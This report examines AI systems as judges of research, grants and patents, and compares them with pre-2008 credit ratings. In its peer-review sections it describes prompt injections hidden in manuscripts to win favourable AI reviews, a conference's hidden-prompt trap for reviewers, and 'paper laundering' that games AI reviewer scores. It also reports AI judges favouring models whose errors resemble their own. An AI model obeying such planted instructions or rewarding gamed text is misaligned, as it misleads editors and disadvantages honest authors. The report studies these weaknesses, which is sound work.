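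### Sorting ideas by where they were published

A journal's decision to publish an article combines the judgements of many people, and such decisions exist for almost every finished piece of research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether AI models could predict these decisions from a research idea alone. They reduced articles published after June 2025 to their question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, results and authors' names. The models guessed which of four tiers of journal, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published each article.

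The table gives the results for 120 ideas in management research, with 30 from each tier. The majority-vote results leave out ideas with tied votes.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
| Best of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Individual editors and board members | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
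| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |

The leading models did hardly better than guessing, mostly because they rated ideas too generously. Six of the 11 never put an idea in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the ideas in the same tier. A funder using such a model to judge proposals would see nearly every one rated as good.

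The same kind of model did much better when it compared two ideas directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast picked the one from the higher tier 74–79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They could evidently rank ideas to some extent but not tell where one tier ended and the next began. Similarly, the human experts agreed moderately about the order of the ideas but hardly at all about the exact tier. A judge that only ranks proposals is useful to a grant funder with a fixed budget, but an investor also needs to know whether even the best proposal is worth the money.

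Training on publication records made a large difference. Gong and colleagues trained small, cheap models on a few thousand ideas from each field, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published it. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. On the 10% of ideas where their confidence was highest, they averaged 94.6% accuracy across the eight fields, so an editor could use them for those ideas and send the rest to people. But that 10% is only 12 or 20 ideas per field.

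The records used for training go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many ideas in the top tier, because journals had become more selective. One of the smaller models dropped from 57.5% to 33.3% when the researchers shortened the ideas to brief statements, so it may have relied on details in the longer descriptions.

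These models learned which ideas journals reward, and Gong and colleagues call journal tier only a proxy for quality. If top management journals overrate fashionable theories, a model trained on their choices will overrate them too, and its mistakes will be scored as correct answers. Every idea in the test had been published, so the models never had to recognise work that no journal should accept, which may make up most of what a funder receives.

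### From a promising idea to a result

An experiment tests an idea more directly than a journal's opinion does. Luo and colleagues (2024) asked AI models and neuroscientists to pick a study's real abstract from two versions, one of which had an altered result. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. This is a narrower skill than choosing what to fund, because somebody had already decided that the experiment was worth doing and the models had only two outcomes to choose from.

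In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well opinions about research ideas match the results of carrying them out. In earlier work, experts had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For the new study, they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them AI or human ideas to carry out. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

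The scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. This erased the AI's original lead, and on many measures the human ideas came out ahead. The judges in this study were people, but an AI judge that had learned to predict their first impressions would have made the same mistake and looked accurate until somebody did the experiments.

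The final reviews were still opinions, although about finished work rather than a plan. Citations provide other evidence but take longer to accumulate. The newsletter Scalene describes ReviewGuard, an AI model said to predict which rejected papers will be highly cited in the long term. Editors could use such a model to find papers that reviewers had undervalued. However, Gong and colleagues doubt that citations are a good guide, because citation counts depend partly on where an article appeared and whom its authors know.

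### Start-ups, shares and look-ahead bias

Investment seems to offer the clearest right answers, because a company either succeeds or it doesn't. VCBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well AI models can predict which of 9,000 company founders will succeed, using anonymised profiles. VCBench estimates that 1.9% of founders in the wider market succeed. Leading venture capital firms pick successes at 2.9 times that rate, or about 5.5% of the time. One of the AI models, DeepSeek-V3, scored more than six times the benchmark's baseline.

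If a sixfold improvement carried over to the real market, about 11% of the founders the model picked would succeed. That would be an excellent result for a venture fund, even though nearly nine in ten picks would fail. The success rate doesn't show what price a fund should pay, or how many successful founders the model would miss, because a judge can achieve a high rate by approving very few people.

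The founders' profiles are anonymous to guard against look-ahead bias, which occurs when a model has already read about the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a model could recognize a student who founded a social network at Harvard in 2004 as the founder of Facebook, and predict success without any skill at picking companies. This advantage is difficult to remove by asking the model to ignore what it knows, because the knowledge may still affect its answer.

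The bias can make an ordinary judge look very good. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of successful and failed companies, and a model can predict 60% of outcomes by skill. If it also remembers what happened to 40% of the companies, it will score

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%.

The model will score only 60% on new companies. A tester who knew that it remembered 40% of the outcomes could correct the test score, but usually nobody knows what a model remembers.

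In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of important economic variables, even when told to use only information available at an earlier date. Hiding names didn't reliably help either, since the models could often identify the company from small clues in the text. VCBench reports that its anonymisation cut the risk of identification by more than 90%, but recognising even a few founders could still affect the results because successes are so rare.

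Tests on shares are also biased by the choice of convenient periods and companies. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested AI trading strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades. The advantages that earlier studies reported shrank considerably, even though look-ahead bias would tend to make the strategies seem better than they were.

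The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as forecasting contests do, because nobody can have read the answer. A system built by the start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such contests. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. After adjusting for question difficulty, the institute gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101.

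Much more capable models have appeared since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Testing newer models the same way would still leave a problem for investors, because contest questions usually have answers within months, and skill at answering them may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

Tests on past research need the same precaution. Rust's team and Gong's team both used recent articles because the models were less likely to have seen them. Gong's team acknowledges that it can't be certain the models hadn't, because AI companies don't disclose all their training data. A preprint may also have circulated for a year or more before a journal published it.

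### Judges that make the same mistakes

All these tests give the error rate of one judge at a time. A funder who wants a second opinion also needs to know whether two judges fail on the same items. Ordinary agreement is misleading here, because two accurate judges will agree often simply by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for this. If two judges have accuracies a and b on questions with k options, and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

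E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to pick the same wrong answer. If the judges actually agree on a share A, their similarity is

(A − E)/(1 − E).

This measure is 0 when the judges agree only as much as independent judges would and 1 when they always agree. Goel and colleagues apply the same principle, using the probabilities that models assign to each answer where possible.

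The models that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles, for example, chose the right one of four tiers about 57% of the time. Independent judges with that accuracy would agree on about 39% of the ideas. The agreement that Gong and colleagues report implies that pairs of their models agreed on roughly 62–70%, if the models used the four tiers about equally, so their similarity was about 0.4–0.5. This isn't quite the correlation in the earlier formula for averaging judges, but with a correlation of 0.45, any number of judges would be worth only about two independent ones.

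Combining these models therefore brought little benefit. In management, a pair scored 60.8%, compared with 59.2% for the best single model, but in four of the other seven fields the pair did worse than the best single model. Groups of three always did worse. Combining human judgments helped more. Junior researchers were right 31.7% of the time individually and 40.8% by majority vote, though the majority figure leaves out tied votes, which probably removed some of the harder ideas.

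Models that haven't had the same special training also share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had similar errors even when different companies made them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

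This trend is a problem for a funder who buys judges from three companies to get three independent opinions. As the judges improve, each will make fewer mistakes, but the others will be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. This bias extends beyond a model's preference for its own writing, so using a judge from a different company may not remove it. It could have contributed to GPT-5.5 preferring Claude's reviews every time, although the former editors mostly preferred them too.

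AI reviews can be alike in their opinions as well as their mistakes. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that AI peer review doesn't produce diverse feedback and that authors can trick it into giving higher scores. King and Worthington worry that AI reviewers will push research towards conventional arguments and conclusions. A journal that replaced two human reviewers with two AI models might miss an objection that only an unusual reader would raise.

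A funder can measure how often judges make the same mistakes if it has enough cases with known answers. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 such cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 15, the second judge catches only five of the first judge's 20 mistakes. When the two agree on a wrong answer, the decision will usually look safe.

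## AI judges in use at journals, funders and patent offices

Researchers can test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with known answers, but editors and grant panels have no such answers. Institutions that use AI judges can therefore report how many people use them, what they cost and whether people like them, but rarely whether their verdicts are right. Most of this evidence comes from AI conferences, where submissions are growing quickly and some reviewers build such tools themselves.

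### How many reviewers use AI

The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers around the world in May and June 2025. It found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, many of them to draft reports or summarise findings (Frontiers, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026). Researchers who like AI may have been more likely to respond, and Frontiers itself promotes AI in reviewing.

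A survey by a rival publisher, IOP Publishing, gave a lower figure. About a third of 348 researchers said they used AI to support their reviewing, according to *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025). IOP doesn't let reviewers write any part of a report with AI. Most of the researchers who used AI said they would be uncomfortable if it assessed their own papers.

Detectors can estimate AI use without relying on reviewers to admit it, as surveys do. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. Emi's company sells the detector, but it classed none of the human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag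 only about eight of ICLR's 75,800 reviews, so most of the 21% are probably classified correctly, unless reviewers have started to write like AI models.

Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since polishing a review's wording shouldn't change its score. This is plausible, but reviewers who rely on AI might be more lenient anyway. Comparing scores the same reviewer gave with and without AI would help separate the two explanations.

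### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

ICML 2026 had one policy that banned AI in reviewing and another that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they caught some of these reviewers using AI anyway.

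The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper, where an AI model would read it but a person wouldn't see it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the trap and mentioned it. The organisers put the probability that they wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

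The conference organisers caught 506 people breaking the ban. Together, these people had written 795 reviews. Many submissions have a designated reviewer, who reviews other papers so that the conference will consider that submission. The organisers rejected the 497 submissions whose designated reviewer had broken the ban.

The 795 reviews were only about 1% of all reviews, but the true rate of cheating must have been higher. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, and the trap mainly caught reviewers who gave the whole PDF to a model and copied its answer. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. An editor who receives reviews from two people therefore can't be sure they are independent, even if both reviewers promised not to use AI, because the same model might have written both.

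### Official AI reviews at AAAI-26

Another large AI conference, AAAI, provided AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase. It finished them all in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its draft review.

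Each AI review was clearly labelled, appeared alongside at least two human reviews, and gave no score or recommendation. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also found AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

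The missing scores may explain part of the preference. A human review could lead to a rejection, which gave disappointed authors a reason to rate it lower, while the AI review never recommended rejection. Authors did prefer AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Self-selection may also matter, since only 575 of the responses were from authors about AI reviews.

Committee members' answers suggest that the AI reviews had a modest influence. Some 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether those changes of mind led to better decisions.

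### A private check before submission

Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google offered authors its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which splits a paper into sections and examines each one. Only the authors saw the feedback. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool checked about 4,500 papers and that authors returned 869 survey responses. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said PAT had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted new experiments.

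These answers are more informative than reports of general satisfaction, because people rarely run new experiments out of politeness. But the response rate was at most 19%. If none of the authors who did not respond ran new experiments, the share who did would fall from 31% to about 6%.

Google researchers helped write both accounts of the programme, which differ on how many authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The retrospective gives 73.3%, while *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives 90.7% of 733 respondents. The latter also reports that 64.8% considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

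Checks like this also mean that a clean report from a later AI review gives an editor little evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious error, and a tool finds 90 of the errors in time for the authors to correct them. That is an excellent result for science, but if the conference then uses the same tool as a reviewer, it may find nothing, because the ten remaining errors are the ones it misses.

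### AI agents rerun 2,226 papers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a much larger check after ICML had accepted its papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, it invited people to have coding agents reproduce the papers' results. Participants published a log of each attempt, and an automated judge checked the logs, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026).

Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It classed 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

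The judge's mistakes could have a large effect on the first two figures, because each paper had about 16 claims. Suppose agents tested all 16 claims in a paper, every claim was false, and the judge wrongly verified 5% of false claims. If its errors were independent, the paper would have a 56% chance of at least one verified claim. If all the claims were true, a judge that wrongly marked 1.6% of them as falsified or contested would do so at least once in 23% of papers. The real error rates may be much lower.

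Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Such conflicts can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answer, because if two teams tested the same claim under the same conditions and disagreed, at least one result was wrong. But some teams ran smaller versions of the original experiments, and a claim that holds for a large model might fail for a small one.

### A funder suspects its reviewers

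In September 2026, the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation considered complaints about two grant competitions, which had received 613 applications. The grants were worth between €60,000 and €200,000 over three years. According to the Croatian news site srednja.hr, the committee reported a "justified suspicion" that reviewers had used AI to write reviews to fit scores they had already chosen. The committee did not say how many cases it suspected or publish any test of the suspicion, so its report is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

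If the suspicion is right, the reviewer in the Croatian case picked the score and used AI to supply the reasons, whereas in the ICLR case Emi describes, AI seems to have influenced the score itself. A panel normally treats detailed reasons as a sign that the reviewer has read the proposal carefully, but a model can write equally detailed reasons for a 2 or a 5. This would also harm applicants, because an appeal has to answer the stated reasons, which wouldn't have determined the score.

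The committee also found many problems with reviewing that were unrelated to AI. Some reviewers gave only brief explanations or contradicted themselves. Average scores sometimes differed by six points or more even after the foundation had asked reviewers to reconcile them. One very low score on a single criterion could get a project rejected. The committee asked panels to read the reviews more closely and suggested using four reviewers per project, but warned that the foundation could barely cope with the number of applications it already had.

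### Patents on molecules that nobody has tested in animals

AI also affects what companies submit to patent offices. Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, and Janet Freilich of Boston University examined patents from 116 "AI-native" companies, which rely on AI to discover drugs. Only 23% of these companies had tested their molecule in live animals before obtaining the patent, compared with 47% of similar traditional firms, according to Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025).

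Examiners are granting patents to AI-native firms on less animal testing, and so on less evidence that the molecules do something useful. This doesn't show that the molecules are worse. Young companies may file earlier because they need patents to attract investors, or they may rely more on tests in cells. Following molecules from AI-native firms and other firms through clinical trials would show whether the missing tests mattered.

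Rai argues that patent law already accepts almost any invention that doesn't defy the laws of physics. If AI makes speculative inventions easy to produce, a company could patent a molecule after little work and deter others from studying it properly. Even unpatented speculation can hinder careful work, because a published description may count as prior art and prevent a later patent.

This second problem could get worse if an AI judge searches the literature more thoroughly than a human examiner. Suppose an AI system publishes a list of a million untested molecules, and a company later spends five years showing that one of them treats a disease. A human examiner might never find the list. A more thorough AI search would find it, and under the present rules the examiner might then refuse a patent to the only people who had shown that the molecule works. Rai proposes a higher standard, under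 which inventors must show that their idea is likely to work and unreliable speculation no longer blocks a patent.

Companies already tailor their applications to avoid objections from examiners. In a separate study, Rai looked at 135 patents from 40 AI-native firms and found that only four mentioned AI, although the firms advertise it. She suspects the firms fear that an examiner would question whether a human was the inventor.

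### Rewriting a paper to please the judge

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to write favourable reviews. ICML forbids this and rejects papers in which it finds such instructions, although its own trap for reviewers used the same weakness in AI models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method, which they call "paper laundering", that breaks no such rule.

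In one study, researchers gave an AI model each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, along with an AI review of it. The model rewrote each paper in a single attempt, without new experiments or human supervision, for about 25 cents per paper. An AI reviewer then scored the new version. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

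Most of the changes were stylistic, such as using words like "robust" and "consistent" more often. Most of the more substantial changes were invented interpretations that the results didn't support. The experiment shows that an AI reviewer's score can rise when the science stays the same. It doesn't show that an unsound paper would be accepted, because the researchers measured the change in score and didn't select papers for being unsound.

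A small increase in score can matter in a competition. Suppose a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by AI score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A typical author who gains 0.45 points by rewriting her paper raises her chance of acceptance from 25% to 41%, if nobody else does the same. If everyone does, her chance returns to 25%. Each author then has to rewrite to keep up, and the only effect for the conference is that the papers sound more alike.

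Baumann and colleagues also measured this last effect by converting each paper's abstract and introduction into a list of numbers that captures its content and style, then comparing the lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after laundering.

### Hullman on integrity and quality

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to keep AI from writing reviews until tests show that it resists gaming and preserves diversity of opinion. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that the first condition is impossible to meet. Nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so any judge has to rely on substitutes, and authors will put effort into those substitutes at the expense of whatever the judge doesn't measure.

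She distinguishes two uses of AI in review. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether the cited works exist, the text is free of plagiarism, and the authors' code reproduces the reported numbers from their data. A paper that fails has a definite problem, but one that passes may still be bad science. Epistemic filtering judges how good the science is from signals a machine can detect, such as whether a result replicates, whether it survives changes to the analysis, and whether the authors registered their plans in advance.

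Hullman considers current AI well suited to screening research for integrity problems, but objects when developers present signals of whether research is sound as if science had already validated them. A false result can replicate reliably. For instance, if some of the test questions leaked into an AI model's training data, the model will do well every time anyone repeats the test. A true result can also fail to replicate because the study was too small. Registering a study in advance suits an experiment with one clear hypothesis but penalises exploratory work, in which researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

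If 90 of 100 versions of an analysis support a claim, that doesn't make the claim 90% likely to be true, because somebody chose the 100 versions and all of them may share the same faulty measurement. Hullman also warns that filtering research by whether its results survive many different analyses could have discouraged early work on language models, whose advantages appeared only under some test conditions.

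She proposes that developers state what a signal is meant to indicate, which decision it should affect, when it will mislead and how authors might adapt to it. The decision matters because a signal can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Suppose 30 of 100 papers are sound, and 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones pass a robustness check. Only 24 of the 52 papers that pass are sound, so accepting them all would be a mistake. But if an editor sent those 52 to experts first, the experts would start with about half the papers and still see 80% of the sound ones.

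This proposal makes a judge's assumptions easier to criticise but doesn't show whether they are true. Hullman accepts this and regards the choice of signals as partly a matter of values. She also doubts that leaving the final decision to people solves the problem, because reviewers short of time or expertise tend to rely too heavily on whatever a system flags. If developers can't say what a warning means, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know how much weight to give it.

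### Will research become more alike?

Reviewers are useful partly because they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of different ICLR papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The difference was much larger in their simulations, where reviews by GPT-5.1 had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for ICLR's human reviews. This may be because the simulations used one standard prompt, whereas real reviewers use different models and instructions. A conference that ran one official system would be closer to the simulation.

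AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models may share a bias, or their scores may reflect something real that people overlook. Human scores better predicted which papers ICLR accepted. But the people making those decisions used both kinds of score and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, so the comparison doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

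AI may also narrow the ideas that researchers start with. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI models propose hypotheses based on the questions in recent papers. Then 6,749 of the papers' authors rated the hypotheses. Models without a reasoning step produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than people did.

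Bao and colleagues then looked at 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts contained no null findings had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing is consistent with AI discouraging null findings, although other things changed in those years too. Authors might also still report null results in the paper while an AI model leaves them out of the abstract. The study concerns AI that proposes ideas or writes text, so it doesn't show that AI judges reject null findings.

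Human judges favour familiar ideas too. The scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. But each scientist compares ideas with her own work, so an unusual proposal that one reviewer dislikes may appeal to the next. If every funder uses the same AI judge, that proposal may be rejected everywhere, as in the economic models of monoculture.

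### The case against waiting

Defenders of AI review reply that human review is already failing. Submissions to the three leading AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2025, and Jayaram and colleagues estimate 74,000 for 2026. AAAI-26 had to recruit over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Hullman describes a possible "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers' decisions become more random. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so researchers submit more of them, and the load increases again.

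Review decisions were inconsistent even before this growth. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that experiments at NeurIPS suggest about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. But they argue that AI reviewers' errors are more correlated than people's, and that the same rewriting trick can work on many AI reviewers at once. This is a good reason not to replace people with AI. It is a weaker objection to adding one AI review to the human ones, as AAAI did, particularly since averaging three independent reviewers reduces their typical error by only about 42%.

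AI can also support human reviewers without judging the paper. At ICLR 2025, people still scored the papers and made the decisions, but an AI tool checked each review it received and privately flagged vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper or an unprofessional tone to the reviewer. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial with over 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews.

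NeurIPS is running a more direct test in 2026. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with AI and little guidance, or with AI and structured guidance. The senior reviewers who assess the reviews don't know which ones had AI help. Because assignment is random, the comparison isn't skewed by differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. But the senior reviewers will judge the quality of the reviews, and a persuasive review can still be wrong about the paper. To measure whether reviews were right, a conference would need to follow the submitted papers for several years, including the rejected ones, which authors often publish elsewhere.

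## What financial markets show about relying on ratings and machine readers

A conference may wait years to learn whether its reviewers were right. Investors often wait as long, but they get clearer answers because a borrower either repays or defaults. The credit ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-documented case of a market relying on a quality signal it couldn't check. They predate modern AI judges, but they show how a judge's error can spread through a market and what evidence later exposed it.

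A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest. Coval, Jurek and Stafford report in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that about 60% of securities built from pools of loans had a AAA rating, compared with under 1% of corporate bond issues. Many of the loans were risky, and the high ratings depended on how banks divided the losses.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

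Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds, each of which pays $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior tranche pays unless both do. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior one 19%, so the bank has made one fairly safe security out of two risky bonds.

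If the defaults have a correlation of r, the senior tranche fails with probability

0.01 + 0.09r.

The chance that both bonds default is 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2, 5.5% at 0.5, and 10% at 1, where the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. Rating agencies had long rated companies one at a time and hadn't needed to estimate this correlation. Now the rating depended on it, just as the value of ten judges' agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

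Banks also combined tranches from many pools and divided the new pool into tranches. The securities from either round are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. In a simulation, Coval and colleagues started with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years. The middle tranche of each pool earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the result in the same way, the new middle tranche earned AAA.

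That AAA rating was very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% would barely change their own rating but would lower the new tranche from AAA to the BBB range. Raising it to 10% would halve the tranche's expected payoff, and raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 instead would cut that payoff by a quarter. The senior tranches of the original 40 pools would lose only 0.01% of their expected payoff if the default probability doubled. The worst errors therefore came from dividing up securities that banks had already divided once.

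The agencies had little evidence on either number for mortgages. Large-scale lending to borrowers with poor credit was recent, and many pools combined loans from the same places and years. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen if house prices fell by 1–2% for an extended period. By the firm's account, Fitch replied that its models would break down completely. First Pacific found the weak assumption by asking how Fitch's models worked, without examining any mortgages on the call, and any large buyer could have done the same.

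House prices fell, and in 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those initially rated AAA. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007 had dropped from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

False assumptions were only part of the problem, because the agency also departed from its own model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the model's output. In 84% of cases, the agency gave AAA to a larger share of the CDO than the model supported, and the average difference was 12.1 percentage points.

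The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency gave AAA to 85.3% and made almost no adjustment. Factors that might justify departing from the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, didn't explain the pattern. The published article, Griffin and Tang (2012), also reports that CDOs with larger adjustments were downgraded more severely.

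The agency also applied a looser standard than its AAA label implied. More than nine in ten of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default-risk limit for AA, the next rating down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, it would have rated the AAA tranches BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

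A rating that is too high is hard to notice in good years. By Fitch's historical figures, about 0.2% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 3.7% of BBB bonds. An investor who held 100 BBB securities that an agency had labelled AAA would therefore expect fewer than four defaults in a decade, and perhaps none in the first two years.

The president of Standard & Poor's, another agency, told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse. A rare catastrophe could explain why so many securities failed together, but it explains less well why the ones with the largest upward adjustments did worst. Here, people overruled a model and made its ratings less accurate, so a funder whose staff can overrule an AI judge should record when they do and compare the outcomes.

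### Who paid for the rating

The banks that issued these securities paid for the ratings. By 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products, more than from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. Banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for one. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and perhaps use another agency's rating.

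This freedom to choose inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each estimate what share of a CDO deserves AAA. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A bank that always picks the highest estimate will get an AAA share that is, on average, about 4 percentage points too high.

Defenders of the rating agencies replied that reputation would keep the agencies honest. A committee of central bankers concluded in 2005 that conflicts of interest were no worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds. After the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined over two million emails, but Griffin and Tang note that the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing messages, such as an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

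Comparing two departments of one rating agency gives better evidence than the emails. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored CDOs afterwards and had different financial incentives. CDOs rated on more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Because both departments belonged to the same agency, differences between companies can't explain the gap. A buyer of AI verdicts could run a similar check by having a second team, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, set up the same AI judge and score the same work.

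### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Applicants who can run the same AI model as their funder can do what the banks did and adjust a proposal until it passes. A company that sells AI verdicts to applicants would have the same reason to be generous as the rating agencies. Buyers of AI verdicts could also repeat the investors' mistake of assuming that a label means the same thing on a new kind of product. Agencies had used AAA for corporate bonds for decades, and investors extended their trust in the label to securities with a much shorter history.

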